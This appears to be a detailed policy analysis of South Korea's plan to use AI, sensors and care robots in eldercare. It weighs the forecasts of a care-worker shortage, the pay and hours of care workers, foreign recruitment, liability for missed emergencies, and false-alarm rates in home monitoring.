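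Others want the system to treat care as skilled work. Kim Dong-seon, one of the experts in The Korea Times' *Korea must treat foreign elder care workers as skilled pros* (2026), says that workers' careers and wages should reflect their skill, whether they are Korean or foreign. She also blames the insurance system for a climate of "compliance over care", in which operators focus on avoiding sanctions. Sensors could make this worse. Once a system records how long each alert went unanswered, inspectors can ask about every delay, and staff may learn to clear alerts quickly instead of staying with a resident who needs them.

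Members of South Korea's National Assembly have introduced three bills on care workers' rights and conditions since October 2024. In February 2026, the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy launched a petition for a basic law on care that would combine a right to receive care with fair pay and decent conditions for caregivers.

Since the road map, the unions' main demand has been a larger budget for care workers' pay and conditions. They called on the National Assembly to provide it on 29 October 2026, three weeks after the Cabinet meeting. Jeon Ho-il, a vice president of the KCTU, said that talks with the government since May had produced an agreement to raise basic pay and allowances such as travel costs, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *돌봄 국가책임 강화하라* (2026).

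The unions would probably join the debate about the technology itself because of staffing rules. In Japan, a government panel considered easing the rules on managers and night staff because workers were scarce. The Nippon Careservice Craft Union objected that easing them before anything had really lightened the work would overload the remaining staff. The panel then limited the change to exceptional cases where the right conditions exist, according to a speech the union's president gave to its central committee in February 2026. Korean ministers could offer a similar guarantee now, before any operator buys equipment in the hope of cutting a night shift.

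### Researchers, facilities and makers: the institutions lag

On the day the road map was released, Seok Jae-eun, a professor of social welfare at Hallym University, told 세계일보 that Korea is late in using AI in care compared with countries such as Japan, given its strong technology. Seok thinks the change will speed up once the government has settled who pays and reformed long-term care insurance. 서울신문's *돌봄부담에 자녀 삶도 흔들* (2026) reports that speakers at a June forum also wanted policy support and secure funding alongside better AI.

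The figures from care facilities fit this view. About nine in ten say they need robots, but only 6.4 percent have any, according to The Asia Business Daily's report on the KDI study. Cost is the biggest barrier, and more than half say they would adopt robots with financial support. These answers don't commit facilities to buying anything, so true demand is probably lower, but the gap between stated need and adoption is too wide to be explained by overstated demand alone.

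Song Yun-a makes this argument in more detail. Long-term care insurance already helps people at home rent some devices, such as automatic toileting machines and wandering detectors for people with dementia. Song would cover more devices and give facilities an incentive to invest. Japan uses subsidies, higher fees, looser staffing rules and checks on results, as 홍 reports. Song would start with the subsidies and fees and would not assume that technology replaces staff, so the proposal should worry the unions less than Japan's full package.

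Makers of companion devices already have products in use. Hyodol, a talking doll made to look like a seven-year-old child, reminds its owner to take medicine. *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reports that 185 local governments had distributed the doll by June 2026. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company that makes it, presents it as a grandchild that older people care for and receive care from.

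변한다 describes visits to 40 older people who looked after the companion robots they lived with. A former foster mother who had cared for more than 100 children called her robot her daughter and worried about its soft legs. A woman who used to run a sewing factory designed clothes for hers. Another, in Mokpo, said that with the robot she could talk without people thinking she was mad. These visits cannot show how common such attachments are or whether they last, but they do show that a companion robot can give people something to do as well as something to talk to.

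Whether the technology is ready depends on the task. Jang Min-su, a researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, says in ZDNet Korea's *돌봄로봇 시대, 고령자 데이터가 핵심* that large language models have removed the barrier to understanding what people ask for. But spoken requests must first go through speech recognition, which gets worse as speakers age and declines sharply after 85. Jang says a model trained on older people's data scores about 87 percent, while one trained on the general population scores 74 percent when older people use it. If those scores measure accuracy, the general model makes twice as many errors.

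Jang proposes collecting data from people who receive care and building models for them. This supports the ministry's plan to develop products with data from the trial homes. It also means the first residents will help train a system while they depend on it, which strengthens the case for settling questions of consent and safety early.

### Those who put safety, dignity and human contact first

Park Min-su, 84, worries about who will look after his disabled son, who is in his fifties, after Park dies. "How am I supposed to trust that thing with my son?" he asked Korea JoongAng Daily. His question matters because the ministry wants to extend the service to people with disabilities in later stages of the plan. Some of them will need it for decades, and after their parents die there may be no relative left to notice if the system stops working.

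If the AI misses an emergency, the fault may lie with the developer, the company that runs the service, or a care worker who did not respond. The institutions that train the workers and the local government that oversees the project may share it. The ministry's call for bids did not divide the legal liability among them. Song Moon-sun, a research professor at Kangnam University, says older and disabled people have almost no chance of proving a defect in a complex algorithm on their own. A local government could say it only handed out the devices, a manufacturer could blame the user, and the company could withhold its records as trade secrets. Song suggests considering "AI care liability insurance" to back up the manufacturers' responsibility.

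Seo Min-su, who heads the ministry's division for AI in welfare and care, replies that liability is a matter for legislation, not ethics guidelines. Seo argues that guidelines cannot assign blame by a uniform rule because the cause differs from case to case. Seo wants a public debate on fault and compensation, and expects legal support and court rulings to refine the system over time.

Seo is right about guidelines, but contracts could settle much of the liability question before the law changes. British guidance on digital telecare, published two days after the Korean Cabinet meeting, recommends setting out each party's role in a failure from the bidding stage and having suppliers look for faults themselves and alert the care provider. The Korean ministry chose its trial contractors in May through a call for bids that did not divide liability this way, but it could still do so in the contracts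 for 2028. If it waited for court rulings instead, the first families affected would have to pay for the lawsuits.

The robotics researcher Kim Ik-jae is also in this group and wants strict safety standards for machines that touch people. Báo Mới also calls for specific rules on who may collect, see and keep data about sleep, toileting and health. A record of when somebody wets the bed is useful to the night worker, but few people would want their children or an insurance company to read it.

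The concern about human contact is about how well staff know residents, as well as loneliness. 변한다 gives the example of a man who normally likes to wash but one day refuses his bath. He may be in pain or ashamed, or the water may be too cold. A worker who has known him for years can often guess the reason from his face or voice, and then ask. Sensors could report that he missed his bath, but the worker may be the only one who can find out why. If a facility cuts the time staff spend with residents, staff lose some of this knowledge and residents have less company.

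People who share this concern disagree about companion devices. The Mokpo woman's comfort is real, and for somebody who gets one or two phone calls a week, the alternative may be silence. But 구's *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* describes older people coming to depend on companion AI, and reports calls for care robots that do more than chat.

### What older people and care workers say they want

Researchers at Kyung Hee University's AgeTech institute put the question to both groups in 2026. In September they surveyed 104 people aged 65 or older who live in the community, and in August and September 115 nursing home workers. Kim Young-sun, a professor of gerontology, presented the results at a forum in October. The Korea Daily published the percentages, from which the number of people follows:

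| Answers from older people | Share | People out of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Want safety checks while using the bathroom or bathing | 32.7% | 34 |
| Want help getting to the bathroom at night | 30.8% | 32 |
| Want help with gas, door locks and wandering when memory fails | 30.8% | 32 |
| Worry that the technology will be hard to use | 41.3% | 43 |
| Worry about a robot touching their body | 31.7% | 33 |
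| Worry that fewer people will come | 29.8% | 31 |

Only two more people chose the first wish than chose either of the next two, so the order of these three is not meaningful. Even if the sample were random, its size means each figure could be off by about nine percentage points either way. The answers do show that older people care about the bathroom, where they are most likely to object to a camera and may have taken off a wearable.

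The workers most wanted help with moving people, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. The single function they chose most often was walking beside a resident and supporting them to prevent a fall (45 workers, or 39.1 percent). In a separate survey, workers with muscle or joint problems preferred robots that turn people, prevent pressure sores, and help with bathing and moving.

Workers therefore most want the machines that touch people, while about a third of the older people worry about being touched by one. But the two groups had different people in mind. The older people surveyed live in the community, and many may never have needed lifting. A nursing home resident whom two tired workers lift out of bed each morning might prefer a steady machine, or might hate it. A better survey would include these residents, and also home-care workers, because the ministry wants to start in homes.

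The institute also belongs to the consortium testing the smart homes, so it has an interest in finding demand. But it published the worries as well as the wishes. Kim said that researchers must verify the effects in practice and that the devices must come with training, maintenance and public support.

People want more than safety. 신 (2026), in *돌봄로봇 도입 시 5년간 8000억 효과…복지부, AI 돌봄 체계 대전환*, lists going out, changing position and using the toilet among the things that older and disabled people who receive care find difficult. A smart home can report that somebody has not left the house for a month, but that person still needs a person or a machine to help them down the stairs.

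### Where the positions meet and where they part

Many of these positions are compatible. The government could raise pay, help facilities buy lifting equipment and settle liability in the same year. Kwon and Kim Ok-nyu, a Sookmyung Women's University professor who studies migration and care work, both warn that foreign workers may stay away or leave if the jobs do not improve. Jeon told The Korea Herald, in an article that The Straits Times carried, that the union decided not to oppose foreign recruitment because "we are ultimately in a shortage". The minister, Song Yun-a and the unions could all support a rule that facilities may not cut staff merely because they have bought sensors.

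변한다 offers a test that most of them could accept. The ministry could ask whether care workers have less back pain and whether residents spend less time waiting in discomfort, instead of counting devices. 변한다 describes companies that introduced new digital systems but kept all the old tasks, which left staff with more data to enter.

The real disagreements are narrower:

- Labour researchers think that better pay and conditions would bring many qualified Koreans into care work, whereas KDI expects a large gap to remain even then.
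- The ministry expects constant monitoring to find emergencies sooner, whereas people such as Park doubt that they can rely on it when nobody else is watching.
- The ministry wants to use the hours that machines save to give each person more attention, whereas KDI wants each worker to be able to care for more people.
- The ministry sees devices as filling hours when nobody would have come anyway, whereas almost a third of the older people surveyed worry that fewer people will come.
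- Song Moon-sun sees a case for insurance that would cover missed emergencies, whereas Seo expects the rules on fault and compensation to develop through legislation and court rulings.
- Seok, Song Yun-a and many facilities want public money to speed up the adoption of technology, whereas the unions want the National Assembly to put more of it into care workers' pay.

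## Whether Korea lacks care workers or acceptable care jobs

KDI and the labour researchers disagree partly because they focus on different years. South Korea has far more qualified people than it needs to fill the care jobs of 2028, if enough of them wanted the work. By 2043 the shortage of care workers may be more than eight times as large, and many of today's qualified people will be old enough to need care themselves.

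### How KDI reached 990,000

The shortage of 990,000 is the number of extra care workers South Korea would need in 2043 to keep each worker's caseload at its 2023 level, if KDI is right about demand and supply. The figure does not measure vacancies.

Demand for long-term care grows fastest between 2030 and 2038, when the first baby-boom generation, born from 1955 to 1963, reaches 75. KDI expects demand in 2043 to be 2.4 times the 2023 level, 세계일보 reports. It counted 710,000 working care workers in 2023 and expects the number to peak at 806,000 in 2034 and then decline. Its projection holds the caseload at 1.5 to 1.9 clients per worker. This ratio looks low because it divides all clients by all workers, including part-timers and people who are off shift. A worker on night duty in a care facility looks after far more than two residents.

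If 710,000 workers met demand in 2023, meeting 2.4 times that demand would take about 1.7 million. Subtracting the shortfall of 990,000 leaves about 710,000, so KDI expects about as many workers in 2043 as in 2023. Almost the whole gap comes from growth in the number of clients, and it would exist even if no workers left the field.

KDI projects a shortage of 332,000 care workers in 2033, 625,000 in 2038 and 990,000 in 2043. Over that decade the country would have to add about 66,000 workers a year and replace everyone who retires. Regional caseloads ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 people per worker in 2023. KDI expects them to range from 2.6 to 4.4 by 2043, with Daegu, Busan, Gangwon and North Gyeongsang all above 3.8.

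The presidential committee on ageing published the same figure of 990,000, with the same caseload, about a year before KDI's April 2026 report, according to KPL's *Republic of Korea expected to face shortage of 1 mln care workers* (2025). The numbers match so closely that they probably come from one estimate, so the committee's figure does not independently confirm KDI's.

The Bank of Korea's separate 2024 projection covers a wider group of jobs, including childcare helpers and the private caregivers whom families hire for relatives in hospital. According to the broadcaster JIBS, the bank put the shortage at 190,000 workers in 2022 and expected it to reach between 380,000 and 710,000 in 2032 and between 610,000 and 1.55 million in 2042. The bank compared job openings with job seekers, and at the time there were 1.23 openings per job seeker. KDI and the bank counted different workers in different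 ways, so it means little that KDI's figure falls inside the bank's range for 2042.

### How much the assumptions matter

김 reports in the newspaper 동아일보 that KDI assumed people will keep taking jobs at the same rates as today. Women who reach their fifties and sixties in the 2030s will be better educated and have more choice of jobs than today's care workers. If fewer of them choose care work, the decline will start before 2034.

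So far the workforce is growing faster than the average pace in KDI's projection. Care institutions had 654,034 registered care workers at the end of 2025, 17,134 more than a year earlier, according to 세계일보's *초고령사회 돌봄 부족…요양보호사, 내후년엔 11만명 넘게 모자라*. That increase is about twice the 8,700 a year needed to take KDI's own count from 710,000 in 2023 to its projected peak in 2034. But annual growth has slowed from 56,770 in 2022, as it must before any peak.

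KDI made a cautious estimate of how many older people will apply for long-term care insurance. If the government makes the insurance more generous, more people will apply and the gap will grow.

KDI also expects the workforce to become less productive as it ages, and researchers conventionally count a care worker over 65 as 80 percent as productive as a younger one. If half the workers were over 65, 100 workers would count as 90, so removing this 20 percent discount would raise the effective workforce by only 11 percent, or about 80,000 people. Part of the discount presumably reflects tired backs and knees, which lifting machines could relieve.

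The estimate of 990,000 extra workers is based on the 2023 caseload, a standard that is not generous. That many workers would only preserve today's single daily visits and night checks every two hours. Giving people in the middle grades enough hours would take more workers.

Some rough variations show how much the result could change:

| Assumption | Workers needed in 2043 | Workers available | Gap |
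|---|---|---|---|
| KDI's figures, rounded | 1.70 million | 0.71 million | 0.99 million |
| The workforce stays at its 2034 peak | 1.70 million | 0.81 million | 0.89 million |
| Demand only doubles | 1.42 million | 0.71 million | 0.71 million |
| Demand only doubles and the workforce stays at its peak | 1.42 million | 0.81 million | 0.61 million |

The last row is very optimistic, since KDI expects demand to double before 2043. It still leaves a gap of about 610,000, nearly as many people as now work in the field. The exact figure of 990,000 is not very reliable, but a very large gap is hard to avoid unless workers spend less time with each client.

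Forecasts for the next few years are much smaller. The research institute of the National Health Insurance Service expects a shortage of 43,447 care workers in 2026 and 116,734 in 2028, 세계일보 reports. The Star's *South Korea may need foreign workers to fill 110,000 elderly care jobs* (2026) gives a forecast of 800,000 care workers needed and 690,000 available in 2028, while 동아일보's *휠체어 갑자기 밀면 놀라” “OK”… K돌봄 배우는 외국인 학생들* (2026) gives a shortage of 135,000 for the same year. Researchers at the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs do not expect the shortage to reach about 110,000 until 2030, according to 아시아투데이.

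The shortage is recent. In *요양보호사 수급격차 분석과 중장기 전망*, 임정미 and 이영광 (2021) estimated that South Korea had a surplus of 17,693 care workers in 2018 and a shortage of 11,694 in 2020.

### What technology would have to save

If South Korea recruited nobody beyond KDI's projection and left the whole gap to machines, about 0.71 million workers would have to do the work of 1.70 million. Each would serve 2.4 times as many clients, so each client would get 42 percent of the worker time that a client got in 2023. A three-hour home visit would shrink to 75 minutes. Some people could manage with that if a machine bathed them or helped them to the toilet, but no machine on sale does either without a worker.

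Song Yun-a forecasts that the caseload will double to 3.7 clients per worker in 2043, which would halve the time for each client. 세계일보 reports 3.7 as the top of KDI's range for 2040, so the caseload in 2043 may be higher.

A smart home frees few of the hours that workers now spend on care, because it monitors people between visits. A care facility could save more time because its staff spend time on rounds. But even there, a machine can save only part of the time that one task takes. If moving residents takes a fifth of the working day and a robot halves that time, it saves ten percent of the day.

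Smaller savings are still valuable. Each percentage point of worker time that technology saves per client reduces the number of workers needed in 2043 by about 17,000:

| Worker time saved per client | Workers needed | Extra workers still to find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 million | 0.99 million |
| 10 percent | 1.53 million | 0.82 million |
| 20 percent | 1.36 million | 0.65 million |
| 30 percent | 1.19 million | 0.48 million |
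| 58 percent | 0.71 million | None |

A saving of 20 percent across all eldercare, including care at home, would be a remarkable success for the ministry. If employers also kept enough workers to hold the workforce at its 2034 peak, the gap would fall from 650,000 to about 550,000. KDI estimates that care facilities could employ up to 63,000 foreign workers if the government applied the hiring limits it already uses in other service industries. Hiring that many would reduce the gap to about 490,000. To close it, the country would still need to attract that many more people or get more working hours from those it has.

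### Few hours and low pay

Current care workers may be willing to provide those extra hours. They worked an average of 93 hours a month, or a little over 21 a week, in the official long-term care survey of 2025, according to 세계일보. On average, they wanted to work 28.1 hours a week. If they all worked the hours they wanted, the same workforce would provide about 31 percent more hours, equivalent to adding more than 200,000 workers at today's hours. This is nearly twice the shortage that the health insurance institute expects in 2028.

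The way South Korea organises home care is probably the main reason its care workers have too few hours even though the country is short of them. Most clients get a single visit, many want it at the same time of day, and workers lose income when a client dies or moves into a facility. In the latest survey, 13.4 percent of care workers who had changed jobs said it was because their employer had stopped giving them work, down from 24.5 percent in 2022. Agencies could give workers a longer day and help clients more by splitting each client's hours into a morning and an evening visit, but workers would need pay for the travel and the break in between.

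The figure of 200,000 is an upper limit. The average includes people whom the insurance pays to care for their own relatives, and the rules generally limit them to one paid visit a day on 20 days a month. Some of the missing hours are also in Seoul and cannot be used in Yeongam. If everyone's hours rose by 31 percent, the gap of about 490,000 in 2043 would shrink to around 220,000. But KDI expects 72.6 percent of care workers to be 60 or older by then, and they may not want to work longer hours.

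Short hours also explain much of the low pay. Care workers earned an average of 1.273 million won a month, against 2.369 million for social workers and 2.205 million for nurses and nursing assistants in the same institutions. Care workers' pay comes to about 13,700 won an hour. The minimum wage in 2025 was 10,030 won, or about 12,000 once it includes the paid weekly rest day that Korean law gives people who work at least 15 hours a week. The union is therefore right that care workers earn close to the legal minimum, only about 14 percent more. At the same hourly rate, however, a 40-hour week would pay nearly 2.4 million won a month, about the same as a social worker's average.

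For someone who has to live on one income, full-time hours would help more than a ten percent raise. Only 27.4 percent of care workers have regular jobs, while 60.4 percent have hourly fixed-term contracts. They had spent an average of 3.1 years with their current employer, the shortest of any occupation in the survey. When surveyors asked long-term care staff for their two main wishes, 86.1 percent named higher wages and 38.8 percent named proper allowances, breaks and working hours.

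Few young people accept these terms. Among the 4,500 staff in the survey, nine in ten of them care workers, only 2.7 percent were under 40, while 17.7 percent were at least 70. Many of today's care workers belong to the baby-boom generation, now aged 63 to 71, whose ageing drives KDI's forecast. This generation will begin to turn 75 in 2030, and some of its care workers will go from providing care to needing it.

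Abuse is another reason to avoid care work. More than half of nursing home staff had suffered verbal or physical mistreatment by residents or their families within a year, according to a 2022 brief from 한국보건사회연구원, the health and social affairs institute. In homes with fewer than 30 places, 32.4 percent of staff had experienced sexual mistreatment. About a third of home-visit care workers had faced demands to work extra time or do chores outside their duties. In the institute's later analysis of the 2022 long-term care survey, the most common type of mistreatment affected about 22 percent of workers, but that survey also covered home-care and day-care staff. Lifting equipment can reduce back strain, but it doesn't prevent abuse or demands for extra chores.

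Even so, people are taking care jobs. *돌봄 취업자 184만, 8년 새 2배…늘어난 일자리는 돌봄·의료뿐* (김, 2026) reports official employment data released on 27 October 2026. In April, 1.843 million people worked in welfare services without accommodation, such as home care, day care and nurseries. That was 155,000 more than a year earlier and over twice as many as in 2018. The industry was the largest of the 234 in the survey.

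The total is a poor measure of the care-worker shortage because it includes childcare and short-hours public jobs for older people. The number of care workers and private caregivers rose by 38,000. In health and welfare as a whole, 29.1 percent of employees earned less than a million won a month, compared with 1.0 percent in manufacturing. Many older people are willing to work on these terms. Social services employed 136,000 more people aged 60 or over than a year before. The sector can still grow by hiring people in their sixties who want or accept a few hours' work, but it can't rely on them once the baby boomers are too old to work.

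### How many would come back

세계일보 reports that 3,044,230 people had obtained a care worker's certificate by June 2025, and 698,521 of them were working in the field. The union is referring to the other 2.35 million. The working share fell from 24.8 percent in 2020 to 22.6 percent in 2024, then rose to 22.9 percent. *'추적60분' 가족이 홀로 떠안았다…무너지는 노인 돌봄 현장* (정, 2026) describes a television documentary about people who left care work because of low pay, insecure work and assaults, and about the families who had to take over.

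If about 2 percent of inactive certificate holders returned to care work, they would fill the 2026 shortage of care workers. Filling the 2028 shortage would take about 5 percent of them, and filling the 2043 shortage would take 42 percent. Many will be unavailable by 2043 whatever the wage, since an inactive holder who is 60 today will be 77.

The pool is probably also smaller than it looks, because a certificate shows only that somebody once qualified. Some people took the course to look after a parent, some have found better jobs, and others are too old or ill for the work. An estimate of how many would return at a given wage would do the most to settle the debate, but nobody involved has published one.

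The survey offers only indirect evidence because it covers people who still work in long-term care and misses those who left for good. Among these staff, 5.5 percent had changed jobs in the previous year, down from 11.4 percent in 2022. This drop seems to contradict the view, reported by 아시아투데이, that the real problem is people leaving because they can't bear the work. Of those who had changed jobs, 21.7 percent blamed low wages, up from 9.4 percent.

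Raising pay to bring care workers back would also mean paying existing staff more, which adds to the cost of each returner. The 698,521 active workers together earn about 10.7 trillion won a year, so a ten percent raise for all of them would cost roughly 1.07 trillion. If the raise brought back the 116,734 people needed in 2028, each returner would earn about 17 million won a year, and the raise for existing staff would add about nine million per returner. If only half as many came back, it would add 18 million. Existing staff would also benefit, and some might stay longer, which this estimate leaves out.

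The Bank of Korea raised a similar objection in 2024. Chae Min-seok, who led its research team, argued that wages high enough to attract more Koreans would make care too expensive and draw workers away from more productive industries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Care Service Workforce Shortage, Projected to Reach 1.55 Million by 2042*. A private caregiver in a nursing hospital already cost 3.7 million won a month on average, about 1.7 times the median income of an older household. But families pay that bill themselves, while long-term care insurance spreads its costs over everyone who contributes. The bank also expected that having families do the work instead would cost up to 77 trillion won a year by 2042, or 3.6 percent of GDP, so a wage increase that let more relatives keep their jobs would recover part of its cost.

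The government need not wait for a national pay deal to find out how many people would return to care work. It now pays care workers in shortage areas an extra 50,000 won a month, about four percent of average care worker pay. The ministry could get a first estimate by comparing the number of registered workers in those areas with the number in similar counties just outside them. It could then test a larger supplement, or guaranteed hours, in a few counties.

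Certifying more people would probably help least, because South Korea already has more than three certificate holders outside the field for every one working in it. 아시아투데이 reports that some people in the field want to revive a lower-grade certificate that takes 240 hours of training. This might bring in a few people who find the present course too long.

KDI agrees with the labour researchers that care jobs must improve and accepts that robots cannot fully replace care staff, according to 경향신문's *내가 늙으면 누가 돌봐주나?”…20년 뒤 요양보호사 99만명 모자란다*. But Kwon does not believe better terms can attract enough Korean workers. The labour ministry expects total employment to start falling around 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jobs to Drop Sharply From 2030* (2026). Every extra care worker will then have to come from another employer, out of retirement or from abroad.

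This reply is convincing for the 2040s but weaker for the years up to 2030, when smart facilities will only be starting to spread and a small fraction of inactive holders could fill the gap. Better hours and pay are the quicker remedy, and machines may matter more later. Raising pay first would also keep experienced workers in the field to test the machines.

### Recruiting abroad

Foreign workers have made almost no difference so far. In 2024 there were 6,644, about one percent of all care workers. More than half of those KDI counted in 2023 were 60 or older. Most (77 percent) worked in the Seoul region, so they do little for the depopulating counties where the ministry wants to start.

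Most of them hold visas for residents, ethnic Koreans from abroad or spouses of Koreans, which let them take almost any job. 세계일보's *노인 돌봄수요 20년만에 2.4배로 폭증 전망…99만명 더 필요* reports Kwon's explanation that they have good reason to choose factory, restaurant or private caregiving jobs, which require no certificate. Foreigners who do qualify may also have trouble finding work. 한겨레21's *요양보호사 자격증이 있어도, 외국인은 취업이 쉽지 않다* (2026) blames harsh conditions and the pay structure for driving foreigners out of eldercare.

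The government created a care visa in July 2024 with a quota of 400 a year. *Few foreign graduates take up Korea's care worker visa* (Lim, 2026) reports that only 41 people had received one by the end of September 2026, with none in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 23 in 2026. Visa holders may work only in residential facilities. Applicants need a degree from a Korean college or university, a care worker's certificate and intermediate Korean. Few foreigners met all these conditions when the scheme began, so the low number does not show that nobody wants the job.

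A better test comes in 2028, when the first students in a new training programme finish their two-year courses. 동아일보 reports that about 780 people had enrolled at 21 colleges in March 2026, most of them from Vietnam, Myanmar and other Asian countries. By October there were 907. One student from Hanoi had a degree in Korean studies but still reviewed terms such as "pressure sore" after class. If most of the first group pass and stay, they will need nearly twice as many visas as the current annual quota allows. They would still fill less than one percent of the shortage the health insurance institute expects in 2028.

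The Migration Research and Training Centre, a Korean migration policy institute, recommends pairing each foreign care worker with a Korean colleague at first to help them settle in, which would take up some of the colleague's time. Another problem, Kim Ok-nyu says in The Straits Times, is that the students must earn a college qualification for a job Koreans can do without one, and the wage system doesn't pay more for it.

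KDI proposes giving foreign care workers extra points towards permanent residence if they work outside the Seoul region. The limit of 63,000 foreign workers would cover about six percent of KDI's gap. In some ageing countries, foreign-born workers make up as much as 20 percent of care staff, according to The Korea Times. Twenty percent of 1.70 million workers would be 340,000 people, the same number South Korea could do without if technology cut the worker time per client by a fifth.

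The Bank of Korea suggested making foreign workers cheaper, either by letting households hire them privately outside the minimum wage or by setting a lower minimum wage for care. It pointed to Hong Kong, where Filipino domestic workers earn three to four times what they could at home. Lower wages might help families who now pay for private caregivers, but would be a poor way to staff long-term care facilities. Foreigners who can choose their jobs already prefer other work at today's wages. A lower wage would keep only those whose visas gave them no alternative, and would make the job even less attractive to the Koreans who hold certificates.

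## Whether round-the-clock monitoring finds emergencies sooner

Even with better pay and more foreign recruits, frail people at home will spend most of the day without a care worker. Sensors can detect an emergency sooner, but help may not arrive any faster, and even faster help may not improve the patient's recovery. South Korea has plenty of data on alarms, far less on response times, and very little on whether users stay healthier or live longer.

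### How quickly the existing service notices

The ministry says that staff may not learn of a collapse for up to six hours. Under its 2026 manual for the emergency safety service, local governments choose their own limit for "no activity", in whole hours up to six. The software labels a home inactive after one hour in which neither the activity sensor nor the radar detects anything. In a sense, the service already meets the road map's one-hour target, but only by showing that label on a screen.

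Most of the delay comes afterwards. On working days, staff must check on inactive homes at least twice, after they arrive and before they leave. If somebody collapses at seven on a Tuesday evening, the first check the manual requires is at about nine the next morning, 14 hours later. At weekends, the central monitoring centre phones inactive homes once a day, but only those on a special list of at most 20 percent of users. For everybody else, a collapse at seven on a Friday evening could go unchecked until Monday morning, 62 hours later.

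These rules are minimums, and a relative, a neighbour or conscientious staff at a local centre may find the person sooner than they require. Still, the ministry could probably shorten many of the longest delays without new AI by paying people to respond to existing alerts at night and at weekends.

The equipment can also miss emergencies. The radar counts a resident as active if it detects breathing or a heartbeat, so it would count somebody who is unconscious but breathing after a stroke as active. The newest wearable calls 119 after a fall unless the wearer cancels within 15 seconds. But if the wearer's heart rate drops to 40 or below, it prompts them to press the emergency button if they need help, which somebody who has fainted can't do.

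People who fall often don't press a call button even when they can. Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne followed people over 90 in Cambridge, England, for a year and reported in 2008 that call alarms were widely available, but that nobody used one in most of the falls that left someone on the floor for a long time. This is the best argument for sensors that need no action from the resident.

### What the service's figures count

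The emergency safety service recorded 385,066 "emergency responses" in 2025, according to 세계일보's *노인 4명 중 1명꼴 혼자 거주…‘응급안전 장비’ 신청할 수 있다*. Of these, 351,872 (91.4 percent) were "no activity" cases, in which staff checked on a resident after a sensor stopped detecting activity. Another 25,083 were emergency calls, and 8,111 were fire alarms.

The newspaper had earlier presented the 2024 total as rescues, under the headline *독거노인 응급구조 3년 새 4배 늘었다* ("emergency rescues of older people living alone up fourfold in three years"). The total grew too fast for that to be right. Responses rose from 182,071 in 2023 to 341,608 in 2024, according to 세계일보's *취약계층 응급상황 대응 4년 새 5배 늘어*, while the number of households grew by only about an eighth. Older people's health cannot have worsened enough in a year to explain the rise. A change in equipment, local limits or what staff record is a far more likely cause.

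The ministry must already have better figures. Under the manual, staff must class an alarm as a real emergency if the person reports harm to their health or property, and put alarms caused by oversensitive sensors, faults or mistaken button presses in a separate category. Local centres have to enter each result by the tenth of the following month. Publishing the two totals would show what share of alarms are real, but not how many emergencies the sensors missed, because a missed emergency produces no alarm. Counting those would require matching the list of users against ambulance and death records.

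From 2015 to 2018 the service sent 597,875 reports to fire headquarters, and 38 percent came from faulty or oversensitive devices, according to 중앙일보's *‘고독사’ 막는 응급안전알림서비스, 노후 기기 오작동으로 오히려 ‘깜짝’*. Cigarette smoke, insecticide and steam could all set off the devices, which sent about 57,000 false reports a year. Equipment problems led to only about 1,800 actual call-outs a year, so if both figures are right, a phone call settled about 97 percent of the false reports. The service has since replaced much of this equipment, so the 38 percent may no longer hold.

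AI check-in calls have the opposite problem, because the warning sign is an unanswered call. Naver's CareCall phones about 40,000 people for 150 institutions. Naver says 90 percent of calls get through, and 96 percent after its operations centre follows up, according to 서울대학교's *초고령사회 AI4AIP 생태계 구축* (2025), a symposium summary. A single round of calls to all 40,000 would leave 4,000 people to follow up and 1,600 still unreached after that. Nearly all of them will be out, asleep or tired of the calls.

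Seo-gu, a district of Gwangju, publishes more data than most on the steps from monitoring to response. It monitors the phone records of 1,680 people at high risk of dying alone. When someone has made and received no calls for a set time, the system phones them, and if they miss a second call, an official contacts a guardian or visits. In 2025 the district made 50,758 checks. The automatic system handled 33,509 of them and officials visited in 6,874 cases, The Asia Business Daily reports. That is about 19 visits a day. The district regards these cases as crises found early, but it has not said how many of the people were in trouble when the official arrived.

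### Rescues

Some of the documented rescues probably saved lives. Herald Business' *'Call 119'* describes a man in his eighties in Daejeon who cried out to his care robot late one July night. The robot connected him to a monitoring centre, and an ambulance crew reached him at about 12:30 a.m. Another man fell out of bed and broke a bone. His phone was out of reach and the relative in the house had a hearing impairment, but his AI speaker picked up his voice. A man in Gumi called for help when his blood sugar had dropped dangerously low. The Asia Business Daily reports that in March 2026 a 90-year-old in Seoul's Seongdong district, bleeding from the head after a fall, asked a speaker for help.

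In all of these cases the person was conscious and could speak. The speaker or robot worked as a hands-free call button, which is valuable and fairly cheap. The cases provide little evidence about the harder task in the road map, noticing somebody who can't call out.

A longer list of rescues would not show how much the system helps either. Suppose a city reports 100 rescues in a year. Perhaps 50 of those people could have reached a phone, and a daughter or neighbour would have found another 30 within the hour. The system then made a difference to the other 20. The list would also leave out any collapses the system missed. To measure the effect, the city has to count emergencies among similar people with and without the system.

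Without a comparison, a raw figure can make monitoring look either effective or useless. The number of people who died alone and undiscovered rose from 3,279 in 2020 to 3,924 in 2024, while the emergency safety service was expanding. This does not mean the service failed, because the number of older people living alone was also rising fast.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

If each of 400 homes, the number in the ministry's trial, had one emergency every two years, there would be 200 emergencies a year. A system that detected 90 percent of them would raise 180 true alarms and miss 20 emergencies. If it also raised one false alarm per home per month, which sounds tolerable to a resident, there would be 4,800 false alarms a year. Only 180 of the 4,980 alarms, or 3.6 percent, would be real.

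The system in this example catches nine emergencies in ten, but only a small share of its alarms are real because emergencies are much rarer than ordinary days. If each home had an emergency only once every ten years, the same system would raise 36 true alarms a year, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A total of 4,980 alarms a year is almost 14 a day, and about one every two days would be real. One emergency worker in Seongnam covers about 366 users, so nearly all of these alarms would fall to a single person. If each false alarm led to a 40-minute visit, including travel, the visits would take 3,200 hours a year, far more than one person works. After a few weeks of finding people asleep or at the market, that person would also start responding more slowly.

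Sending an ambulance to every alert would put other people at risk. The whole emergency safety service covers about 277,000 households. One false alarm per home per month would add up to 3.3 million a year, about as many as all the ambulance runs in South Korea in 2024. More than a third of those runs already took no patient to hospital, according to 동아일보's *다리 멀쩡한데 “택시비 아끼려” 119 불러… 응급환자는 14%뿐* (2026). A Seoul firefighter told the newspaper that a few needless calls at once can delay help for a cardiac arrest by more than ten minutes.

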